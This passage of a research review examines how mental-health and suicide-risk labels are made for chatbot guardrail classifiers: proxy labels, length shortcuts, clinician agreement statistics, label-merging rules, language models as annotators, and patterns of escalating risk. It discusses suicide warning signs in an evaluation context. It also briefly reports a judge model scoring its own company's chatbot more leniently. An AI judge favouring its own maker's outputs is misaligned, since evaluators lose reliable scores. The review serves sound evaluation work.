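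| Dataset | Posts | Labels | Style only | Style and surface | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 715 | Human | 0.739 | 0.679 | −0.060 |
| Twitter | 2,863 | Human | 0.701 | 0.617 | −0.084 |
| Twitter | 6,218 | Automatic | 0.504 | 0.567 | +0.063 |
| Reddit | 3,110 | Automatic | 0.681 | 0.658 | −0.023 |

Adding the surface features lowered the score by an average of 0.072 with human labels and raised it by an average of 0.020 with automatic labels. The score rose on one of the two automatically labelled datasets and fell on the other, so their average is a poor summary. The contrast between human and automatic labels is clearest within Twitter, where differences between platforms can't explain it.

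Llama-3-8B, a general language model given only three examples, showed a similar gap on Twitter, scoring 0.80 against the human labels and 0.52 against the automatic ones. This gap would be expected if many tweets by people with a diagnosis express no distress, because the model may classify such a tweet correctly and still be marked wrong under the automatic label.

These results have limitations. The human-labelled Twitter set leaves out stress keywords, which would by itself make surface features less useful there. Hassan's main statistical test gave a clear result, but a more conservative test of whether the pattern could arise by chance from the way the features were grouped gave p = 0.092. Nobody measured how well the annotators of the human-labelled tweets agreed.

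Hassan also replaced the words in the posts with their parts of speech. On the human-labelled Reddit posts, the style model's score barely changed, from 0.739 to 0.734. Hassan takes this as evidence that the model does not depend mainly on specific words. But a scrambled version scored 0.742, so this test can't show that the model relied on sentence structure.

The study adds to Ernala and colleagues' findings by showing that the source of the labels can change which features are useful. It has no clinical diagnoses, so it can't show which labels are closer to the writers' actual condition.

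### Text length as a shortcut

A shortcut can involve how much users write as well as which words they use. In eRisk, a yearly competition, systems read Reddit users' discussions one round at a time and try to identify those labelled depressed as early as possible. Chiu (2026), in *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2*, analysed the training data for one entry, which covered 909 users, 102 of them labelled depressed. At every round, the median user labelled depressed had written about 2.6 times as much text as the median control.

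On this dataset, a rule based only on word count would probably do better than chance. Chiu's system uses word count as an input, both to estimate the probability of depression and to determine when to raise an alert. Every version in the comparison keeps this input, so we don't know how much of the score depends on it.

Depressed people may really write more in such discussions, or the difference in eRisk may come from how the organisers selected the users. In SMHD, the depression group wrote longer posts than controls, averaging 45 words against 26, but only about half as many, so the total word counts were similar. A classifier that had learned from eRisk to rely on total words would lose that advantage on SMHD.

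A classifier that relies on text length would do even worse on a chatbot, where the amount of text depends largely on the task. It would rate someone who pastes in a 3,000-word report as more depressed than someone who writes one line about feeling hopeless. Evaluators can check for this by scoring a rule that uses only the word count, and by cutting every user's text to the same length before testing the classifier. Cohan and colleagues also suggest limiting the length and number of posts.

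Every version of Chiu's system also gave nine control users a probability of depression above 97%. These users wrote with empathy about depression, either in other people or in their own past. If some of them had been depressed before, whether "control" was the right label depends on whether the depression label is meant to cover past episodes. On the official test, a version that also read other participants' posts had a positive predictive value of 80%, compared with 71% for the version that read only the user's own. Sensitivity was almost the same, at 65% and 66%. Chiu thinks the surrounding discussion helped the classifier distinguish people who write about depression from people who have it.

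### Labels from clinicians

In *CRADLE BENCH*, Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues (2025) tried to get better labels by having mental-health professionals label the posts. Three of the four annotators had training in psychology and one was a clinical social worker. The four labelled 600 Reddit posts for testing and 420 for development. The labels cover seven types of crisis: active suicidal ideation, passive suicidal ideation, self-harm, domestic violence, rape, sexual harassment, and child abuse or endangerment. Annotators also marked each crisis as ongoing or past, and could give a post several labels.

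This fixes some of the worst faults of proxy labels, because the label now depends on what the post says rather than on which forum it came from. All the posts came from forums about crises, mental health or loneliness, yet the annotators found no crisis in 186 of the 600 test posts. They also ignored general statements about self-harm and posts about a friend's experience, so someone worried about a friend no longer counts as at risk. User D from the previous section mentioned a suicide attempt from ten years ago, which would be labelled a past crisis.

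A label may not have its usual clinical meaning, though. CRADLE Bench counts ideation as "active" only if the post mentions a method, intent or preparation. It labels ideation "passive" if the post expresses a wish to die but mentions none of these. Message 11 in the birthday-dinner conversation is active ideation under the usual clinical definition but would probably be passive under CRADLE Bench's. A classifier trained on one definition would make systematic errors on a test that used the other.

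Most of the labels also rest on one person's reading. Two annotators independently labelled the 60 posts in each of the first three rounds, but later posts had a single annotator. A psychologist then reviewed 131 test posts where the original label differed from the answers of GPT and Claude models. This review can catch slips, but it misses mistakes that the annotator and the models share. It also tends to favour those models when Byun and colleagues score them on the same test, because a revised label is more likely to move towards the models' answers than away from them.

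Some labels are too rare to score reliably. The test set contains nine cases of ongoing child abuse and four of past passive ideation, so missing one of those four lowers the sensitivity for that label by 25 percentage points.

For the training data, Byun and colleagues used GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of clinicians to label 4,287 further posts, and kept the 4,181 on which at least two models gave the same answer. On the test posts, the same voting method matched the clinicians' labels exactly in 84.5% of cases, slightly more than the best single model. If the training posts are similar, roughly one in seven has at least one wrong or missing label.

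A model trained on the vote can also learn errors the voters share. For instance, the language models tended to report child abuse when both people involved were minors, a case the annotators' rules excluded. Training on the voted labels raised Llama-3.3-70B's share of exactly correct answers from 72.8% to 77.8%. But its average sensitivity across the labels fell from 74.0% to 70.6%, so it missed more crises, especially the rare kinds.

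Nobody examined the people who wrote the posts. A label of active ideation means that a clinician found it in the text, but the writer may have exaggerated, and someone whose post was labelled "no crisis" may have left out the most important part. Having clinicians read the posts makes the labels much better descriptions of what people wrote, but the labels remain untested as evidence of the writers' condition.

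### From forum posts to chatbot conversations

How much this matters for a guardrail classifier depends on what the classifier is meant to detect. If it only has to detect what users express, its labels don't have to match a diagnosis, and the failure of the schizophrenia proxies is not a reason to reject clinicians' labels of the text. Many people with a diagnosis are also in no immediate danger. But a company that trains its classifier on users' self-reported diagnoses and then says it detects people at risk is making the kind of claim that Ernala and colleagues found to be wrong.

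A classifier may learn shortcuts whichever label it is trained to predict. If it is trained on crisis forums, it may rely on their vocabulary and flag a nurse who asks about suicide prevention or a student writing an essay on depression. It may also miss someone who describes their distress in plain words. A good test set includes messages from all of these people.

The way people write carries over less well from forums to chatbots. Forum users write to strangers, so they have a reason to name their problem and give some background. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a shopping list may mention poor sleep in one message and loneliness in another without ever naming a problem. The setting matters even within Reddit. Ma and colleagues cite a study by Ireland and Iserman in which the same users wrote differently in anxiety-support forums than in neutral ones. But people may also tell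 a chatbot things they would never post, as Sophie Rottenberg did.

SMHD gives a rough idea of how hard it is to detect a condition that users don't mention. With all mental-health posts removed, the classifier with the best F1 for depression found 45% of the depression group, and 67% of the users it flagged belonged to that group. It had at least 50 posts from each user, while a guardrail classifier may have only a dozen short messages.

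CRADLE Bench's annotators also followed a cautious rule, giving a post a crisis label only if it contained clear indicators. That makes sense for a post that tells a whole story. But if annotators applied the same rule to single chat messages, they would probably label the poor sleep, the unanswered friends and the hopelessness in the birthday-dinner conversation "no crisis" each time, and a classifier trained on those labels would learn to ignore them. A dialogue dataset derived from CRADLE Bench still starts from posts that annotators labelled under this rule.

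Shani and Stade suggest checking a proxy against an established clinical measure, even if only for some of the participants. A chatbot company could do this by inviting 300 consenting users to a clinical interview soon after a conversation. Suppose the interviewers found 50 users at risk, and the conversation labels had marked only 20 of those 50. The labels would have a sensitivity of 40% for the users' actual state, and a classifier that reproduced them perfectly would miss the other 30.

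## Disagreement among clinicians and other annotators

Clinicians who read the same conversation often label it differently. They tend to agree more on whether a user is at risk than on when the risk became visible, and in one study they hardly agreed on whether a chatbot had replied well. These results are hard to compare because researchers use several measures of agreement, which can give very different values when risk is rare.

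### Measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items that two annotators label the same way. With three or more annotators, researchers report either the share of items on which everyone agrees or the average raw agreement across all pairs.

Some of this agreement is luck. If two annotators each call 96% of messages safe without reading them, they will still agree on about 92% of the messages. Chance-corrected coefficients allow for this:

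coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. Three common coefficients have this form but estimate chance agreement differently:

- **Cohen's kappa** compares two annotators. Chance agreement is how often they would match if each handed out labels at random, at that annotator's own usual frequencies.
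- **Krippendorff's alpha** uses the pooled frequencies of all annotators. It works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, and on an ordered scale it can treat a near miss as a smaller disagreement than a distant one.
- **Gwet's AC1** assumes that little agreement is due to chance when one label dominates. With two labels, if a share *p* of all labels are "risky", chance agreement is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is close to zero when risk is rare.

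The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates how much of the variation in numerical scores, such as ratings from 1 to 5, comes from real differences between the items rather than from differences between raters and random error. ICC(2,1) measures the reliability of a single rater's scores and counts a consistent difference in strictness as disagreement. If one clinician scores three replies 3, 4 and 5 and another scores them 1, 2 and 3, they rank the replies identically, but ICC(2,1) is only 0.33.

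By common rules of thumb, an alpha of at least 0.8 is reliable, an alpha below 0.67 is too low to support conclusions, and an ICC below 0.40 is poor.

### Why rare labels pull the measures apart

Suppose two annotators label two datasets of 1,000 messages each and disagree on 40 messages in each dataset. In the first dataset each annotator flags 500 messages, and in the second each flags 40.

| Messages each annotator flags | Both flag | Only one flags | Neither flags | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
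|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 480 | 40 | 480 | 96% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 40 | 20 | 40 | 940 | 96% | 0.48 | 0.96 |

Raw agreement is 96% in both datasets. But in the second, kappa's estimate of chance agreement is 92%, so 96% is only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. AC1's estimate of chance agreement is 8%, so AC1 is close to 1. Alpha is almost identical to kappa here.

Farinhas and colleagues report that three psychologists labelled the 1,134 user messages in the MindGuard test set. All three agreed on 94.4% of the messages, yet alpha was only 0.57. A message counts as unsafe if at least two of the three flagged it, and 3.7% of messages met that threshold.

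These figures allow a rough reconstruction of how the psychologists voted, assuming that every split was two against one, between "safe" and one kind of risk.

| Psychologists who flagged the message | Messages (estimate) |
|---|---|
| All three | 24 |
| Two | 18 |
| One | 46 |
| None | 1,046 |

On these numbers, the average pair of psychologists agreed on 96.24% of the messages and would have agreed on 91.25% by chance. Alpha is therefore (96.24 − 91.25) / (100 − 91.25), or 0.57. AC1 for the same labels would be about 0.96.

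When labels are this rare, alpha is close to the probability that a second annotator also flags a message that the first one flagged, and this probability is easier to interpret. It is 20 out of 40, or 50%, in the invented dataset and about 58% in MindGuard.

Farinhas and colleagues call the agreement high and attribute the low alpha to the imbalance between the categories. Kappa and alpha do fall as a label becomes rarer, even if annotators are just as careful, so comparing alphas from datasets with very different rates of risk is misleading. But a high AC1 mostly reflects agreement on the thousand or so messages that nobody found worrying. An evaluator uses this test set to find out whether a classifier catches the unsafe messages, and a second psychologist would have repeated only about three in five of the first one's flags.

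### Agreement on whether a user is at risk

*Expert, Crowdsourced, and Machine Assessment of Suicide Risk via Online Postings* (Shing, Nair and colleagues, 2018) reports some of the highest agreement. Four specialists in suicide risk rated 245 Reddit users who had posted in SuicideWatch, a support forum for people with suicidal thoughts and those worried about someone else. The specialists placed each user at no, low, moderate or severe risk, and the average alpha between pairs of specialists was 0.81.

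Two of the specialists received only short definitions of the four levels and relied on their training. The other two also received a guide to four groups of risk factors: a person's thoughts, feelings, access to means and circumstances. Alpha was 0.84 between the two with the guide and 0.77 between the two without it. Shing and colleagues take this as evidence that the guide helped, but with only one pair in each condition, the gap may reflect the individuals. The specialists without the guide agreed better with those who had it (0.80 to 0.83) than with each other.

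Crowdworkers who used the long guide reached an alpha of only 0.55, on a larger set of 865 users. When they disagreed with the specialists, they mostly rated the risk higher. Of the 115 users whom the specialists' consensus placed at moderate risk, the crowdworkers' consensus placed 51 at severe risk. It placed only 2 of the 44 severe-risk users at low or no risk. Labels from crowdworkers might therefore be good enough to choose posts for a clinician to review, but a classifier trained on them would probably raise many false alarms.

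The specialists had more information than someone labelling single messages in a chatbot conversation, which made their task easier. They read up to five posts before giving a rating, and everyone they rated had chosen to post in a forum about suicide.

In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, five psychologists labelled the user messages in 662 simulated conversations, with either three or all five labelling each conversation. Alpha for the kind of risk was 0.79 for whole conversations and 0.60 for individual turns. AC1 was higher for turns (0.88) than for conversations (0.80), because most turns were safe while the conversations were spread fairly evenly over the three categories. A reader who saw only AC1 would conclude that psychologists agree better about single turns.

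In most conversations, the psychologists placed onset at the same turn. When they differed, they were 1.97 turns apart on average. A classifier that flags risk two turns after the onset marked by one psychologist may therefore be on time according to another. All five psychologists were licensed in the US and worked mainly in the cognitive behavioural tradition, so a more varied group might have differed more.

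Annotators find it especially hard to agree on early signs of a crisis. In *Expert-Level Crisis Detection in Mental Health Conversations*, Byun, Lott and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to convert posts from CRADLE Bench into 600 dialogues, called CRADLE-Dialogue. Two pairs of mental-health professionals labelled each turn, marking both early, ambiguous signs and explicit disclosures. Within each pair, the professionals gave identical labels to between 92% and 97% of turns. But most turns were labelled as containing no crisis. When Byun and colleagues excluded those turns, average kappa was 0.75 for one pair and between 0.51 and 0.54 for the other.

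For early signs of an ongoing crisis, kappa was just under 0.6 in the first pair and between 0.30 and 0.43 in the second. For past rape, which people tend to disclose in plain terms, it was between 0.86 and 1.00. The samples are small, but the pattern is bad for multi-turn detection because the signs that would allow an early flag are among those the experts disagree on most.

### Agreement on whether a chatbot replied well

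In other studies, clinicians judge the chatbot instead of the user. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its clinicians agreed between 71% and 77% of the time on whether a reply about mental health, suicide or emotional reliance was desirable. These figures are not corrected for chance agreement. If the clinicians found half of the replies desirable, chance agreement would be 50% and the corrected figure would be 0.42 to 0.54. If they found 80% desirable, chance agreement would be 68% and the corrected figure would be 0.09 to 0.28.

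Three psychiatrists agreed poorly when they rated AI replies for *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). The team wrote 90 messages from invented users, varying how severe the problem was and how directly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered every message, giving 360 replies. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practising with the rating scales and discussing their differences, then scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors without knowing which model had written it.

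The ICC for a single psychiatrist's scores ranged from 0.09, for how clearly the chatbot stated its limits, to 0.30, for active listening. When the three psychiatrists' scores were averaged, the ICC was still only 0.22 to 0.56. On the factor about limits, alpha was −0.20, so the psychiatrists agreed less than chance would predict. On this factor, one psychiatrist scored 332 of the 360 replies as 2, including 163 of the 170 that another scored as 4.

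In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists explained how they had judged the replies. Expert A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed replies that did no harm. Expert B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and considered a safe but cold reply a failure if it made the user close the chat. Expert C stressed cultural context and gave a high score for limits only if the chatbot explicitly said that it was an AI and not a professional. Expert A gave a high score for limits if the chatbot suggested professional help and did not claim to be a therapist. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the scores differed because the psychiatrists held different but defensible clinical philosophies.

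They also conclude that disagreement was greatest where safety matters most. On a five-point scale, scores deviated by an average of 0.60 points for replies that risked supporting suicidal ideation and 0.46 points for replies about ADHD. The difference is statistically significant but small, and replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations produced as much disagreement as those about suicide.

Some of the low ICCs may have less to do with philosophy. If most of the replies were of similar quality, the small variation between them would by itself lower the ICC. The paper also describes 5 on the two harm scales as the best score in one place and as the most harmful in another, so it is unclear whether Expert C, who gave average harm scores above 4.7, thought the replies were nearly harmless or very dangerous.

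Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) found much better agreement on a similar question in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, which tested VERA-MH, an automated benchmark of how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. Six clinicians from the company Spring Health rated 90 simulated conversations, three clinicians to each, on five aspects of the chatbot's behaviour, including whether it detected potential risk, asked about it directly and guided the user to human care.

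The three clinicians' alpha was 0.77, and all three agreed on about 75% of the ratings. When two clinicians differed, the most common combination (27.5% of cases) was "best practice" from one and "high potential for harm" from the other. The scoring rules contribute to these extreme disagreements, because a different answer to a single item can move a rating from one end of the scale to the other.

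### Error to remove or difference to keep

On one view, disagreement is mostly error that better instructions and more practice would reduce. Bentley and colleagues' results support this. Their clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific items, trained beforehand and received feedback after every 30 conversations. Between the first and second rounds of labelling in CRADLE-Dialogue, kappa for ongoing active suicidal ideation rose from 0.44 to 0.90 in one pair of annotators and from 0.40 to 0.75 in the other. For early signs of an ongoing crisis, it rose in only one pair. The two rounds used different dialogues, so practice may not fully explain the increases, but clearly defined categories seem easier to learn.

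Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training would have helped their three psychiatrists agree. The psychiatrists had already practised together and understood the scales, but they disagreed about what a chatbot ought to do. Longer discussion might only have made them conform. There may also be no correct answer to find. As Expert B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* likewise treats disagreement about onset as normal in risk assessment, since experienced clinicians can reasonably differ on when the evidence is strong enough to act.

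Bentley and colleagues' higher agreement doesn't refute this. They acknowledge that all their clinicians worked for the same company and may have shared its habits and risk policies. The psychiatrists' dispute about limits shows how both views can be partly right. If the question on the form had been whether the reply stated that the chatbot was an AI and not a professional, all three could have agreed, because anyone can check that. They would still have disagreed about whether a good reply has to include that statement.

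In the birthday-dinner conversation from the opening section, three clinicians with a clear definition might agree that message 9, where the user says the family would manage fine without them, expresses a sense of being a burden. They could still disagree on whether a service should respond to it.

Asking clinicians to label the same items again a few weeks later would help show whether they disagree because of random errors or different standards. A clinician who contradicts their own earlier labels as often as they contradict colleagues is probably making random errors, while one who repeats the same labels but still differs from colleagues has a stable standard. Jafari and colleagues could not check this because each psychiatrist rated each reply only once. However, differences as one-sided as those on the factor about limits are unlikely to be random.

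Their study is also weaker evidence about guardrail classifiers than it appears from its numbers, because the psychiatrists rated the quality of replies, not the presence of risk. Two psychiatrists can agree that a user is suicidal but disagree about what the chatbot should say. Studies in which experts labelled what users wrote are a better guide to disagreement about risk itself. In those studies, alpha ranged from about 0.6 for single messages to about 0.8 for whole conversations or users. The psychiatrists' disagreement becomes directly relevant if the reference standard is based on what response a message requires.

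### Rules for merging labels

Evaluators usually merge the annotators' labels into one to score a classifier. The table applies three simple merging rules to the estimated votes in MindGuard and to the birthday-dinner conversation. In that conversation, three clinicians placed onset at messages 7, 9 and 11, and the classifier raised its flag at message 11.

| A message is risky if flagged by | Unsafe messages in MindGuard | Onset in the dinner conversation | Delay of the flag |
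|---|---|---|---|
| Any annotator | About 88 | Message 7 | 4 messages |
| A majority | 42 | Message 9 | 2 messages |
| All annotators | About 24 | Message 11 | None |

The rule for combining annotators' labels can change a classifier's score more than a real improvement would. Suppose a classifier flags exactly the 42 messages that a majority of the MindGuard psychologists considered unsafe. It scores perfectly under the majority rule. If one psychologist's judgment is enough to label a message unsafe, the classifier's sensitivity is 48%, because it misses 46 of the 88 unsafe messages. If the psychologists must be unanimous, its sensitivity is 100% but its positive predictive value is 57%.

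*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* uses the any-annotator rule because missing a real risk could lead to a death. But a single careless or very cautious annotator can then make a safe conversation count as risky, and each added annotator makes this more likely. If each annotator independently flags 5% of safe conversations, 14% of them will count as risky with three annotators and 23% with five. Some conversations in that study had three annotators and others had five, so the rule was stricter for some than for others.

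Farinhas and colleagues used a majority vote, which is less sensitive to one person's mistakes. But if only one of three psychologists notices a subtle sign, majority voting excludes it from the labels, and a classifier that detects it is scored as wrong. Requiring unanimity excludes even more signs and leaves mostly explicit statements. These are the easiest to detect, so testing only on them would overstate the classifier's performance.

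Shing and colleagues used a statistical model that estimates each annotator's reliability from the pattern of agreement and gives more weight to the more reliable ones. This works well if there is one true answer and annotators sometimes miss it. But if an annotator disagrees with the rest because they apply a different clinical standard, the model will treat that standard as error.

In CRADLE-Dialogue, the two annotators gave identical labels to 323 of the 600 dialogues. For the remaining 277, a professional from the other pair of annotators labelled the disputed turns without seeing the original labels, which produced a majority for 132 dialogues. A senior psychologist decided the last 145, so the final labels for nearly a quarter of the dialogues depend at least partly on one person's judgment. In 59 of these 145, at least two of the three annotators agreed on which crises were present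 but placed them at different turns. The final labels don't show which of them were disputed.

The alternative is to keep every annotator's label. In the dinner conversation, the evaluator would report all three delays instead of choosing one. For MindGuard, an evaluator could report sensitivity separately for messages flagged by one, two or all three psychologists. A classifier might catch all 24 messages that all three flagged but few of the 46 that only one flagged. It would then be good at finding clear cases and poor at finding debatable ones, but readers couldn't tell this from a single sensitivity figure.

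Jafari and colleagues favour keeping the disagreement and suggest that annotators state their clinical approach before they start. They regard averaging as a policy choice because it determines which errors a system makes and who bears the risk. They also propose that services treat disagreement as a reason for caution or human review.

A service that keeps all the labels still needs a rule for deciding whether to respond to each message, but it can use a different rule for each type of response. For instance, it could show a crisis banner if one psychologist in three would have flagged the message, and alert a relative only if all three would have.

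### Language models as annotators

Language models can label thousands of conversations in the time a clinician needs for a few. Farinhas and colleagues used one to label the simulated conversations they trained MindGuard on, taking the majority vote of several runs. Voting reduces random variation but can't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

Bentley and colleagues tested whether a model can stand in for clinicians. GPT-4o rated the same 90 conversations using the clinicians' instructions and items, and reached an alpha of 0.81 with the clinicians' consensus. Three other models scored between 0.77 and 0.82. A consensus contains fewer individual mistakes and is easier to agree with, so GPT-4o's higher alpha doesn't show that it rated better than the clinicians, whose alpha with one another was 0.77. When Bentley and colleagues counted GPT-4o as one more rater alongside the clinicians,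 alpha was 0.76, practically the same as among the clinicians alone.

The models did less well on the most serious ratings, identifying 77% to 85% of the cases that the clinicians' consensus rated as having high potential for harm. Agreement also appeared weaker in conversations where users were at lower risk or disclosed less, although these subgroups were small.

The clinicians also rated how much risk each simulated user was in, and their ratings matched the level written into the user's instructions only 72% of the time. In 53 of the 59 mismatches, they saw less risk than the designers had intended. Evaluators who use the intended level as the label, without having a clinician read the conversation, would therefore often count a conversation as riskier than a clinician would.

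Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, found that agreement between models depends heavily on what they are judging. GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each rated 3,000 chatbot messages. Alpha was 0.80 for whether there was a crisis that called for a human to step in, but only 0.24 for how empathetic the chatbot was. The crisis judgement is much closer to what a guardrail classifier does, so this result is encouraging for using models to label explicit crises.

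The models applied very different standards when rating how well the chatbot had handled a crisis. Claude rated 30.8% of the replies as failures and Gemini only 9.7%. Gemini also scored replies from Google's model about one point higher on a 0-to-5 scale than the other two judges did. Averaging the three judges' scores would retain some of this leniency. A panel of models works best when their errors are independent, but models trained on similar data may share errors.

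Keeman and Keeman compared the models' ratings with those of one psychologist, who had helped to design the rating scales. They then trained a smaller model on ratings corrected using the psychologist's scores. Training raised its kappa with the corrected crisis labels from 0.65 to 0.82. They describe these results as directional until a study with several human raters is complete. The improvement shows that a small model can learn one expert's standard, but not whether other experts share it.

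Even a perfect match with a large panel of clinicians would not make a model's labels valid, because the clinicians can all be wrong. Agreement is also easy to raise in ways that make labels worse. If the instructions said to flag a message only when the user mentions suicide explicitly, clinicians and models would agree almost perfectly on the dinner conversation, because they would all flag message 11 and ignore the hopelessness in message 7.

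Running a model more often doesn't help either, because it can consistently miss the same subtle sign. When Bentley and colleagues ran each model five times on the same conversations, alpha between the runs was 0.92 to 0.98, far higher than among the clinicians.

The specialists in Shing and colleagues' study agreed well on which Reddit users were at high risk of attempting suicide in the near future, but nobody followed those users to find out who attempted suicide. Even clinicians who assess patients in person predict later self-harm poorly, so there is little reason to assume that these specialists were right, and a model that reproduced their ratings would repeat any mistakes they made.

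## The forms that growing risk takes, and how it is labelled

Annotators who disagree about onset may have different ideas of how risk grows. "Risk that builds" can mean an explicit disclosure that comes late, several weak signs that matter only together, gradual worsening, a sudden change, or drift over days or sessions. A classifier that reads one message at a time can detect only some of these, so evaluators need to know which their labels cover.

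### Acute warning signs and signs that call for assessment

Rudd, Berman and colleagues (2006), in *Warning signs for suicide*, distinguish warning signs from risk factors and present the American Association of Suicidology's list of warning signs. A risk factor such as childhood adversity can affect someone for a lifetime, so it is little help in judging whether they are in immediate danger. Warning signs concern the short term, and *Examining contemporaneous and temporal associations of real-time suicidal ideation using network analysis* gives abrupt changes in sleep or mood as examples.

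The association's list, described in the opening section, divides warning signs into acute signs and a broader set that calls for assessment. Health.mil's *Warning Signs and Screening*, based on 2024 US guidance for treating soldiers and veterans, lists three signs similar to the acute ones: talking about suicidal thoughts, seeking access to lethal means, and making preparations such as saying goodbye. A user can express any of these in one message, so a message-level classifier could in principle catch them if the wording is plain.

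The broader signs, such as poor sleep and withdrawal, are common among people who are not suicidal, but they become more worrying when several occur together or when they are new. *Warning signs of suicide*, a leaflet from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), urges people to get help "particularly if the behavior is new or has increased recently". A single message rarely shows whether a behavior is new or has increased. "I slept four hours" is more worrying from a user who slept well until last week than from one who has slept badly for years.

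Both groups of signs can help people decide when someone needs a response, but neither is a forecast. According to *Factors related to suicide's unpredictability*, research suggests that "IS PATH WARM?", a mnemonic for the association's list, is not a valid way to predict who will attempt suicide.

### Five patterns

The table gives an invented example of each pattern. The last two columns concern message-level classifiers, first without and then with the earlier conversation as input.

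| Pattern | Example | Can it catch this from the message alone? | Can it catch this with the conversation so far? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late disclosure | After ten messages about a tax form, a user writes that they want to die | Yes, once the user discloses it | Yes, once the user discloses it |
| Weak signs that add up | A user mentions poor sleep, later asks how to find a new home for their dog, and then how to write a will | No | Yes |
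| Gradual worsening | "Rough week", then "I'm not coping", then "there's no point in anything" | Only when one message is bad enough | Yes, and possibly earlier |
| Sudden change | A user who has joked for an hour about a holiday writes "cancel it, it doesn't matter now" | Usually not | Yes, if the earlier messages show how the user normally writes |
| Drift over sessions | Over six weeks, a user stops asking for dinner ideas for friends and starts writing every night that nobody else listens | Rarely | Only if the input includes earlier sessions |

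"Yes" means that the input contains the necessary information, not that a classifier will use it well. A later section covers experiments that test this by spreading the same signs over more messages.

Late disclosure is the easiest pattern to detect, but some people may never disclose. *Psychometric Evaluation of the Revised Suicide Crisis Inventory (SCI‐2) in Germany* cites a meta-analysis in which 50% to 60% of people with suicidal thoughts did not disclose them to clinicians. *Symptoms of the suicide crisis syndrome and associated risk factors* examined the records of 710 patients admitted to acute psychiatric care. The 72 with the most symptoms of this proposed syndrome, which is based on warning signs other than suicidal thoughts, had reported fewer such thoughts in the month before admission than the other patients. Staff nevertheless judged them to be at high risk more often. This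 doesn't show that they were more likely to attempt suicide, but a classifier that relies on explicit statements could miss people like them.

Weak signs can add up to a risk even when each message is harmless on its own. In the table's example, the question about the will makes the risk apparent only because it comes last. If the user had asked it first, the question about the dog would have done so instead. An annotator who marks onset at the last of the three messages attaches the label to that message, but the label describes the whole sequence. A classifier trained on that message without its history would learn to treat questions about wills as dangerous.

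A conversation can also combine these patterns. In the birthday-dinner conversation from the opening section, weak signs add up until message 9, and an explicit disclosure follows at message 11.

### Labelling changes in mood

In *Identifying Moments of Change from Longitudinal User Text*, Tsakalidis, Nanni and colleagues (2022) labelled changes in mood instead of states. They used text from TalkLife, an online network where people support one another with their mental health. A "switch" is a sudden shift in mood from positive to negative or the reverse. An "escalation" is a gradual change in either direction, for instance from neutral to negative to very negative.

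The team took 500 timelines from 500 users, containing 18,702 posts. Each timeline covered about two weeks around a point where the user began posting more often or less often, and contained between 10 and 124 posts. Three annotators with humanities degrees read each timeline in full. They marked where each switch began, the most extreme post of each escalation, and all the other posts that belonged to each change.

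The annotators often disagreed. The table shows how many posts given a label by at least one annotator got the same label from the others.

| Label | At least two of three agreed | All three agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 30% | 8% |
| Escalation | 50% | 19% |
| No change | 89% | 69% |

These percentages exclude posts that nobody gave the label, so the many posts without any change do not inflate them. The only native English speaker marked almost twice as many switches as each of the other annotators, including very subtle ones. Tsakalidis and colleagues kept a label only if at least two annotators had chosen it, which left 885 posts in switches and 2,018 in escalations. This rule dropped 70% of the posts that at least one annotator had marked as part of a switch. If the native speaker was noticing real changes that the others missed, the rule removed some of the labels most useful for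 early detection.

The team then compared models that classified each post separately with models that read the whole timeline. The best model of each type used BERT, an early language model, and the timeline version added a component that processed the posts as a sequence. Macro-F1 here is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels.

| Model | Switches: positive predictive value | Switches: sensitivity | Escalations: positive predictive value | Escalations: sensitivity | Macro-F1 |
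|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each post alone | 26% | 32% | 40% | 48% | 0.534 |
| Whole timeline | 40% | 26% | 57% | 46% | 0.580 |

Reading the timeline made the model's flags more reliable but did not help it find more of the changes. For a guardrail, that would mean fewer false alarms and slightly more misses. The best model read each timeline in both directions, so both it and the annotators could use later posts to label earlier ones, whereas a classifier in a live conversation has only the messages sent so far.

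The model's errors show why sudden change is hard to detect. Most TalkLife users write in a negative tone, and the model learned to treat that tone as normal for everyone, so it mostly reported a switch when a post was joyful. One user wrote several warm, cheerful messages to the community and, in between, posts about being tired, in pain and unwilling to see anyone. The annotators marked the gloomy posts as the switch, but the model marked the cheerful ones because they were unusual for TalkLife, though not for this user.

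The model found long escalations more easily than short ones. Its sensitivity was 56% for the most extreme post of an escalation and 41% for the other posts. Many of the most extreme posts mentioned self-harm, so a classifier that read each post alone might also have caught them. The earlier posts, which the model missed more often, would have given more warning.

A change in mood doesn't always indicate risk. For example, a user who announces a new job after weeks of waiting has had a switch in mood, but for the better. Tsakalidis, Chim and colleagues (2022), in *Overview of the CLPsych 2022 Shared Task*, connected mood changes to risk by asking research teams to find the changes first and then estimate each user's suicide risk, using those changes if possible. Labels for mood changes also miss users who get worse without any change in what they post.

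### When the order of posts helps

*Characterization of Time-variant and Time-invariant Assessment of Suicidality on Reddit using C-SSRS* (Gaur, Aribandi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the order of a user's posts helps to estimate suicide risk. Four psychiatrists placed each of 448 Reddit users in one of four categories based on the Columbia scale: suicidal ideation, suicidal behaviour, suicide attempt, or "supportive", for users who help others, often by describing their own past struggles.

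One model scored each post separately and then processed the scores in chronological order. The other joined all of a user's posts into a single text, regardless of when the user wrote them.

| Group | Positive predictive value, with order | Positive predictive value, without order | Sensitivity, with order | Sensitivity, without order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | 64% | 52% | 100% | 100% |
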